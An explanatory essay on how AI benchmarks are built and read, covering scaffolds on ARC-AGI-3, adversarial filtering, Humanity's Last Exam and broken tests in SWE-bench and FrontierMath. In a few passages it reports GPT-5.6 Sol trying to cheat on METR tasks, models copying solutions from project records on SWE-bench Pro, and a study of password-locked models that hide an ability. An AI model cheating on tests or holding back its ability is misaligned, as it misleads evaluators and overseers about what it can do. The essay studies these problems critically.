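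Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large are easier than their size suggests, because they need a boat that holds at least four, and the group can then cross by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time, so each answer was short. The models still began to fail at around eight discs, which is strong evidence that the output limit wasn't the only problem.

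Another of Apple's results holds up despite the criticism. When the researchers gave the models a step-by-step method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size of puzzle. This suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out a plan, since the models no longer had to find one, although people quoted the result as the most damning finding. Even rare errors can ruin a long list of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 77% chance of finishing eight discs without a mistake, a 36% chance of finishing ten, and practically no chance of finishing 15.

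Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed how much this matters in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave a small OpenAI model the method, asked for one move at a time, and chose among repeated answers by vote. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle without an error. The surrounding software tracked the position and caught mistakes, so the result can't be credited to the model alone. Still, the model could evidently choose the next move when it was given the method and had only that to do.

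The models Apple tested are now several generations old, so we can't infer from the problem sizes at which they failed where the models of 2026 would fail. The study is still useful as an example of a test in which the answers got longer as the problems got harder.

### Separating the demand from the ability

In each of these disputes, a critic named a feature of the test that might have caused the failure. A tester can check this by varying that feature while holding the ability fixed. Hu and Frank use arithmetic to illustrate the difference between the ability being tested and a test's other demands. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the same sums into word problems changes what else the test requires.

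For the altered alphabet, a tester could give a model three kinds of question.

| Question | Requires counting | Requires finding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The original puzzle | yes | yes |
| The same puzzle with a number beside each letter of the alphabet | hardly | yes |
| "Which letter comes two places after *k*?" | yes | no |

If the model fails the original puzzle and the plain counting question but solves the numbered version, counting was the obstacle. If it can count but fails both versions of the puzzle, it probably can't find the rule. The tester should also give people the numbered version.

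An easier version of a question isn't always fairer. Hu and Frank used a problem in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, and the correct one is $1.50. A model that guesses between those two answers will be right half the time, far more often than if it had to write its own answer. Its score may therefore rise on the easier version even if it has no hidden ability to reveal.

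Changing the answer format can also change which ability is tested. Asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of the moves themselves, shortens the answer, but the model no longer has to work through the moves. It may remember the program, which is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. A better test would keep ten discs and the same rules, start the model from various positions along the solution, and ask for the next 20 moves each time. If the model did well on these but still failed to produce all 1,023 moves in one go, the cause would be the length of the task.

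The tester can't learn from the experiment whether length should count. Someone studying whether models can plan may treat a slip at move 600 as irrelevant, like the student's dropped carry. But a company that wants a model to run a thousand-step process unattended should treat the same slip as a failure of the ability it is paying for.

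## Tools, memory and scaffolding

A company that gives a model a thousand-step process will usually add software that stores results, runs calculations and checks each step, much as Meyerson's team did for the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. Any score then reflects the model together with its scaffold, its tools and its budget of computing time or money. A tester can change the score by changing the scaffold, tools or budget, without altering the model.

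### What "can" means

Someone who says that a model can do a task may mean only that it succeeded in one fixed setup, such as a certain prompt, no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens. A single published test can support this claim, and others can check it by repeating the test.

A stronger claim is that the model can do the task in some setup. The evidence is the best result anyone has got. One genuine success is enough, even if it took months of work and every earlier attempt failed.

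Customers usually want to know what a product will do for them, so a tester needs to test the version on sale, with its normal settings, safeguards and usage limits. Developers don't always test that version. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that when OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the released version was not the one tested.

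A failure counts against the first of these claims only for the setup in which it happened, and it can't refute the claim that some other setup would work. A model that fails with 20 different prompts may still succeed with another prompt, a calculator or ten times as long to work, just as the student who got 47 times 86 wrong in her head could have got it right with a pen.

### A game without instructions

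The effect of a scaffold is unusually well documented for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts.

Nobody tells players what the keys do or how to win. An easy first level lets them discover the basics, and later levels combine what they have learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as flowers, so that language and culture wouldn't help. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people.

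A person sees the grid on a screen, while a model receives it as text. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, asks for an exact action, and adds, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model may name its action in ordinary words or use a structured format. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the software asks again if a structured answer is invalid, so the model can correct a misplaced comma without losing a move. ARC Prize gives the model no calculator, code or web search.

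When the benchmark came out, the best score among the leading models was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

### What the model could remember

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed Pokémon FireRed, did badly on the much simpler-looking games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness.

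Models of this kind write private reasoning before each reply. The harness discarded that reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. Suppose at move 12 the model presses a key, sees a blue square shift, and concludes in its reasoning that the blue square is its piece. If its reply contains only the name of the next key, that conclusion is gone by move 13, and the model has to work out again from the record which piece it controls.

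The harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold no more than 42 grids at a time. One level that the foundation mentions takes about 50 actions. The harness could therefore delete the start of that level before the model finished it.

OpenAI replaced both features. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and *compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting its oldest part. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. Sol now finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

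The model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the settings. OpenAI ran the test itself and had an interest in a higher score. It reports only the combined gain, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed. Some of the public games may have been in Sol's training data, but that would have helped it under the official harness too.

Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so we can't compare it with the 38.3%, which comes from a different set. ARC Prize's April paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its later testing policy describes them as harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which comes from the semi-private games.

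ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had already looked for the causes of low scores in 160 replays and reasoning traces from those two earlier models. OpenAI credits this analysis with inspiring its own, and OpenAI's researchers at first got a similar impression from Sol's games, that the model "didn't appear too bright". A transcript shows that a model is confused, but a person who couldn't remember her last thought would look confused too, so the researchers had to restore the model's memory and run the games again to find the cause.

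### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published both results in September 2026. The *Standard harness* carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The *Provider Adapter harness* also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form the tester can't read, and uses compaction. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows the score and total cost at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

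| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The best Standard result cost about $475 a game, and the best Provider Adapter result cost about $340. More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

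The harness also changes what a tester would conclude about how much reasoning helps. In the Standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned more. In the Provider Adapter harness, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, as the technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Perhaps Astra spends much of its effort in the Standard harness recovering what it had already worked out.

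Retained reasoning alone can't easily explain the 96.7% score, since a model with reasoning switched off should have little to retain. Better access to the earlier part of the game may have mattered more. These scores don't show which mattered more, because the two harnesses differ in both respects. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores probably mean little, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

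Astra also improved on its predecessor, Sol, when both used the Standard harness, scoring 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored in a different harness, which attributes the harness's contribution to the model. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

OpenAI changed some of its published figures too. TNW, citing the magazine *Fortune*'s comparison of archived pages, reports that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in the draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live version. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the effort level with the best score. *Fortune* also found five figures that had changed after publication. One was Sol's score on the ExploitBench test, which went from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level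 that customers can't buy, so it may be misleading about the product even if it is accurate for the model. OpenAI said it was looking into changing that figure back.

Even a careful tester's summary can omit the test conditions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column as 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. By November 2026, the column also contained 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of these entries identifies the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

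### Software that knows the test

A harness can raise a score by restoring something the model lacked, or by doing some of the work for it. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated the extreme case of the latter with a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions. Any model inside that program would get the same score without understanding the games.

Before the benchmark came out, the foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tried them on the other public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

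The harness's benefit was very uneven, but the evidence doesn't show that it was confined to games the researchers knew. The foundation concluded that a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games, and The Decoder describes one of the two games as known and the other as unfamiliar. But TR87, where the harness helped, is not among the three games the foundation says the researchers worked on. If they hadn't seen it, the harness carried over to at least one new game and failed on another.

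The result also shows that Opus 4.6 could do better than its 0% on TR87. With the right strategy built into the software, the model played almost as efficiently as the human standard. It received the grids in the same text format both times, so the format can't have made the game impossible. The result doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the strategy.

Developers have since reported scores from 5.2% to 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and most are unverified. One system scored 99.0% and cost $400 to run, while another scored 38.1% and cost $18,000, so spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. The leaderboard doesn't name every system's model, so the spread can't all be attributed to scaffolds. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims nearly 100% for its own harness and says that a specialised harness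 called Schema has a similar score. These developer claims show at most what a model can do with a great deal of help on games its developers could study.

Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. That score is good evidence that Gemini can follow a manual, but ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether a player can work out a game without one.

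### Where to draw the line

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, responded to OpenAI's July experiment by distinguishing benchmark-specific harnesses from general-purpose settings, The Decoder reports. He objects to harnesses that are built specifically for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3.

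Retained reasoning and compaction are clearly permitted, while the program that replays human solutions is not. The Duke harness is also excluded, because its builders had ARC-AGI-3 games in mind. Other cases are less clear, such as a system on the community leaderboard that writes a small program to imitate the game, checks it against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. That strategy contains no facts about any particular game, and a scientist might study an unfamiliar machine in much the same way, but someone chose it because it suits this sort of test.

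The line between a model and outside help can also move. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, began as an addition made by outside researchers. OpenAI later built the idea into o1. A tester who excluded all outside help would have counted those written steps as assistance in 2022 and as part of the model two years later, although they served the same purpose. The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 criticized ARC-AGI-3's ban on harnesses, the software set up around a model, comparing it to banning chains of thought on ARC-AGI-1. momom2 predicted that the games would become easy once developers trained models to set up harnesses for themselves.

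The foundation has a strict rule because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the engineers around it. It argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need anyone to prepare it for a particular task. This justifies excluding the Duke harness, but not discarding a model's reasoning after every move, because keeping that reasoning doesn't depend on any engineer's knowledge of the game.

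OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its products use, since those best match what customers get. This is sensible for testing a claim about the product, but works less well for comparing companies, because each will recommend the settings that suit its own models. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

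Using the same minimal harness for everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. If one company trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another trains its models to put their conclusions in their replies, a harness that keeps only the replies gives the second company an advantage. The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. However, a tester who uses provider-designed software has to trust more of what she can't inspect. She can't read the preserved reasoning, and the foundation acknowledges that a model may be using tools behind the company's interface without her knowledge.

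ARC Prize now allows both a common harness and the model maker's own, and labels their results separately on the grounds that they measure different things. Readers can see both how models compare under common conditions and how each performs with its maker's settings, which a single ranking can't show.

### A memory and a notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so counts as part of his mind. Critics reply that something can constantly help a mind without being part of it.

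A tester who takes away Otto's notebook will learn how much he remembers without it, but not whether he can find the museum with it. She can report both results without settling the philosophical dispute, as long as she doesn't present his unaided memory as a measure of whether he can find the museum.

The dispute matters more when she compares Otto with someone else. The people who played ARC-AGI-3 had no outside tools, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Suppose a tester could erase a human player's thoughts after each move and hand the player a list of past moves. The player would probably do much worse, and nobody would treat the score as a measure of how well people learn new games. When testers compare a model's score with human scores, letting the model keep its reasoning between moves gives it something the human players already had.

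The Standard harness is still defensible. The prompt tells the model that its whole reply will come back on the next turn, so the model can use its replies as a notebook. Otto manages because he writes down what he'll need, and a model that doesn't do this when it can lacks a useful skill. Astra may be better at this than Sol was, since ARC Prize observed it inventing a compact shorthand to keep track of a game. But OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages that remain in the conversation, so they may have had little practice in putting everything important into a reply. That is a real weakness if the test is meant to measure note-taking, but if it is meant to measure learning, the need to take notes is an auxiliary demand.

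It also matters who wrote the notebook. Otto's notes record things he found out for himself. If a friend had copied the answers to an exam into it, his mark would show only that he could read. A summary of the moves a model has already made is like Otto's own notes, while the manuals Gemini received are like the friend's answers. I find who wrote a memory a better guide than whether it sits inside the model or in the software around it, since a company can move it from one to the other without changing its contents.

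### Tools, scaffolds and budgets in other tests

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, shows how much tools can matter. In November 2025, Moonshot AI reported that its model Kimi K2 Thinking answered 23.9% of the text-only questions correctly without tools, and 44.9% with web search, browsing and a program for running code.

The two scores are like marks on a closed-book and an open-book exam. Someone choosing a research assistant would care more about the open-book score, because assistants can look things up, while someone studying how much a model learned in training would want the closed-book score. With an open-book score, the tester also has to check that the model didn't find the answers online.

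A scaffold can make a similar difference even when the model has the same tools. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, includes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the project's leaders, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, so the first score alone would have led people to badly underestimate the model.

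*Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports how much scaffolds affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. Switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Differences that large can easily reverse the order of two models on a leaderboard.

Karten's *Continual Harness* compares two scaffolds on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with the same model and the same connection to the games. Neither scaffold had access to the rules. Karten's own scaffold, which revises its instructions and stored skills as it plays, scored 20.54% and cost $774. The other, Hermes, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. A developer testing his own work may put more effort into making it succeed, but a bigger budget can't explain the better score.

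In other cases, a larger computing budget does explain the improvement. The preview of o3 that scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 reached 87.5% when OpenAI gave it 172 times as much computing power, which cut its share of wrong answers by about half. An evaluator with only the smaller budget would have been wrong to treat an accurate score at that budget as the most o3 could do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern when it had models attack simulated computer networks for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. This took no special expertise, since the person running the model only had to let it continue. A criminal willing to pay for more tokens could therefore get better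 results than an evaluator who stopped early.

### Looking for an upper limit

To find the upper limit of a model's ability, a tester has to make a serious attempt to raise its score. She can try other prompts, better tools and more computing power, and see whether the results level off. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, she hasn't found the model's limit. The evidence for a limit is stronger if several teams using different methods reach about the same score.

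Evaluators can also test how well their methods find hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring it out without the password.

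This helps with the problem, seen in the networks that learned to recognise shapes, that additional training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. A handful of examples is unlikely to teach a model advanced mathematics from scratch, so a large improvement after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability. But a model that was never locked may fail for other reasons, so an evaluator who can unlock these models might still miss what another model can do.

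When thorough elicitation fails to produce a capability, it shows only that certain people couldn't produce it with certain methods and a certain budget. That can be enough for a decision. A hospital doesn't need to know whether a future scaffold would make a model good at diagnosis, since it will use the scaffold it has. A developer deciding whether a model could help attackers needs a wider margin, because attackers will keep trying new setups after the test ends.

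### What a capability claim has to state

The statement "GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the result. The score measures efficiency relative to people. ARC Prize ran Astra once at high reasoning effort on 55 unpublished games, without instructions or extra tools. OpenAI's software kept the model's private reasoning between moves and summarised long games. The run cost $18,817.

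For other tests, the claim should also include the exact version of the model, what it could look up or run, and whether the people who built its scaffold had seen the tasks. A tester who tried several setups should say how many and whether she is reporting the best one. Someone evaluating the product also needs to know whether customers can buy the same setup at a price they would pay.

A claim about a model's ability should also state how successes were counted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on some tasks. METR (2026) put Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. When it left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When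 it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

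## Choosing the questions and marking the answers

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in how METR marked the model's attempts to cheat. A marking rule can therefore change a model's result even after the model has finished the test. The designer's choice of questions can also change the result.

### Keeping the questions a model fails

When all the leading models score above 90% on a benchmark, it barely distinguishes between them. Designers who want a harder benchmark often use *adversarial filtering*, in which they test possible questions on existing models and keep only those the models get wrong.

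Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. A designer throws away the 600 that A got right and makes a new test from the other 400. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B gets about 240 of the 400 right, or 60%. If B fails the same questions as A, B also scores 0%.

The models did equally well on the full set, but their scores on the filtered test can differ by 60 points, or both can be low enough to make the models look incapable. B's filtered score depends as much on how many of its mistakes it shares with A as on how good B is.

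Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four existing datasets separately with each of 18 language models, then tested all 18 on each filtered version. To filter a dataset, they trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right.

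In MNLI, one of the datasets, models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guesses are right about 33% of the time. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the set filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models evidently made many of the same mistakes, since filtering with one model lowered the scores of all the others.

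The filter still put the model used in it at the greatest disadvantage. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on the questions it had helped select, and none rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models, partly because their scores were now so close that a few answers could move a model several places.

People can also write questions to fool a particular model, with immediate feedback on whether they have succeeded. On two rounds of questions written this way against RoBERTa-Large, most models did no better than guessing, and RoBERTa-Large itself did markedly worse. When a model scores below chance, the questions are steering it to wrong answers, so its score is a poor measure of what it doesn't know.

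Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models, and not using the model that did the filtering to judge how hard the questions are. They don't reject adversarial filtering itself. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for the much larger models of 2026, but A would still score 0% on the questions it got wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent benchmark built this way is *Humanity's Last Exam*, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports.

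Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on four leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also had to try text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short written answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the human reviewers. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but about four in five attempts still failed to stump the models. The models' successes on those attempts don't count towards their scores on the exam.

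The launch scores look different when we separate the models that took part in the screening from those that didn't.

| Model | Used in screening | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% (text only) |
| o3-mini | no | 13.4% (text only) |

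The first four models scored above zero mainly because a model may answer differently on a second try. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Four models scored lower than random guessing could. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8% of the marks. Many of these questions may have more than five options, which would lower the 4.8% figure, but the screening may also have favoured questions with wrong options that models tend to choose.

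The launch scores couldn't show what share of expert-level questions a model could answer, because the contributors had already set aside most of the questions that models got right. They also couldn't settle close comparisons between models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions and o1 scored 7.8%, but o1 was one of the models used to select the questions and R1 was not.

They did show that the models of early 2025 failed many of the same questions. Grok 2 played no part in the screening and still scored only 3.0%, so it was not like B with independent errors. Every question had at least one author who claimed to know the answer, which supports the designers' claim that models lagged behind the best human specialists but doesn't show that any one specialist would have done well on the whole exam.

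Scores then rose quickly. In November 2025, when Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9%, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. In April 2026, Anthropic reported about 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, also without tools. A new model can score higher on a filtered test just by making different mistakes from the models used to filter its questions. Grok 2's result suggests that this effect was small at launch, so most of the later rise was probably real improvement on questions of this kind. Phan and colleagues had expected fast progress and wrote that even a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

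### Tests aimed at the remaining gap

Humanity's Last Exam sought questions that models fail, whether or not most people would fail them too. The ARC-AGI puzzles are also meant to be easy for ordinary people. Suppose a group of people and a machine attempt the same 1,000 varied tasks, with these results.

| | People succeed | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Machine succeeds | 600 | 100 |
| Machine fails | 200 | 100 |

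Suppose people score 80% on a set of 1,000 tasks and a machine scores 70%. If a test designer keeps only the 200 tasks that people can do and the machine can't, people will score 100% and the machine 0%. Keeping only the 100 tasks that the machine can do and people can't would reverse those scores.

A test that favours machines over people would be easy to build. It might ask candidates to add 50-digit numbers in their heads, or to read a 500-page report and answer questions on it a minute later. People would score close to zero, but hardly anyone would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

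Designers of tests that are easy for people have good reason to leave out tasks that machines already do well, because they want to find out what machines still can't do. A driving instructor similarly spends most of the lesson on the manoeuvres a pupil gets wrong. This is a sensible way to teach, but the share of manoeuvres the pupil fails in those lessons doesn't measure how well the pupil drives.

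In December 2024, when he reported o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet extended the approach to judging whether artificial general intelligence has arrived. He wrote that we will know it has when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, the 200 tasks in the table count against the machine, and the 100 that only the machine can do make no difference. The standard requires a machine to have no weaknesses relative to people, so a machine could be more capable than people in most respects and still not meet it.

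Designers also replace these tests as models improve, so scores on the newest one tend to be low however able the models are. Claude Opus 5, for instance, solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 but did much worse on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only one of these results would either overlook what the model still couldn't do or underrate it. The time it takes for models to do well on a new test is more informative than their scores when it comes out.

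### How filtering collects faulty questions

Adversarial filtering keeps questions that models fail, so it can keep questions whose answer key is wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing it.

Suppose a designer keeps only the questions a model fails, and the key is wrong for 50 of the original 1,000. A model that gets 80% of the 950 sound questions right fails 190 of them. It is also marked wrong on the 50 faulty ones, unless it happens to make the same mistake as the key. The designer keeps 240 questions, of which 50, or 21%, are faulty, compared with 5% of the original set. Filtering with a better model raises the share of faulty questions, to 34% if the model gets 90% of the sound questions right.

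Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left questions on which those people agreed less. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam was hard to check because so few people could do it. Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. They later had experts examine samples of 200 questions, revised or removed questions with problems like those the experts found, and estimated that experts disagreed with the published answer on 15.4% of the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to count. Some of the experts who disagreed were wrong themselves, for example because they had missed a decades-old paper.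 But if the key were wrong on all 15.4%, a candidate who knew every correct answer would score about 85%.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, uses tests instead of an answer key. Each task comes from a bug that the developers of an open-source program have already fixed. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and tries to fix the bug by changing the code. The marking software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, most of which the developers wrote for their own fix.

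OpenAI had already tried to remove bad tasks in 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 of those 500 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

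One flawed task concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program. A user wanted the diagrams to show what type of data each part of the program expects. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name, but the task description doesn't give that name. A model that produces correct diagrams but gives its function a different name will fail because the tests can't start.

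About 35% of the audited tasks had tests that were too strict in this way. Another 19% had tests for things the description left out. In one case, the developers had repaired three faults at once, but the task described only one. Models often repaired that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress had seemed to slow, which may have been largely because the models were approaching the limit of the test.

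OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three of them, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

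Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but we can't expect the two errors to cancel out. A good programmer who has never seen the official repair can't know that the function must be called `get_annotation`, but a model that has memorised the repair can reproduce the name. Exposure to the answers can therefore raise a model's score on the flawed tasks without making it better at programming.

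OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

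This time, the reviewers also found tests that let incomplete repairs pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes, which had already led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

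OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in blaming the test for their failures. But it published examples that other engineers can check, and its evidence of leaks counts against its own model. The audit of SWE-bench Verified also covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it was well suited to finding correct solutions marked wrong but likely to miss bad solutions marked right. The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks, so we can't infer from it how many of the other 362 have faulty tests.

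### A mathematics key that few people can check

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems written by experts, each with a single answer that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that a typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours and the hardest would take days. Few people have both the skill and the time to verify such an answer.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When Epoch released the corrected version in June, it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it had corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7.

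If all 19 of those Tier 4 problems had wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original version. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. This makes sense because a wrong key takes marks from every model that solves the problem. A leaked answer does more damage to a ranking because it helps only the models that have seen it. The old FrontierMath scores could still show which of two models was better at mathematics, but they understated how good both were.

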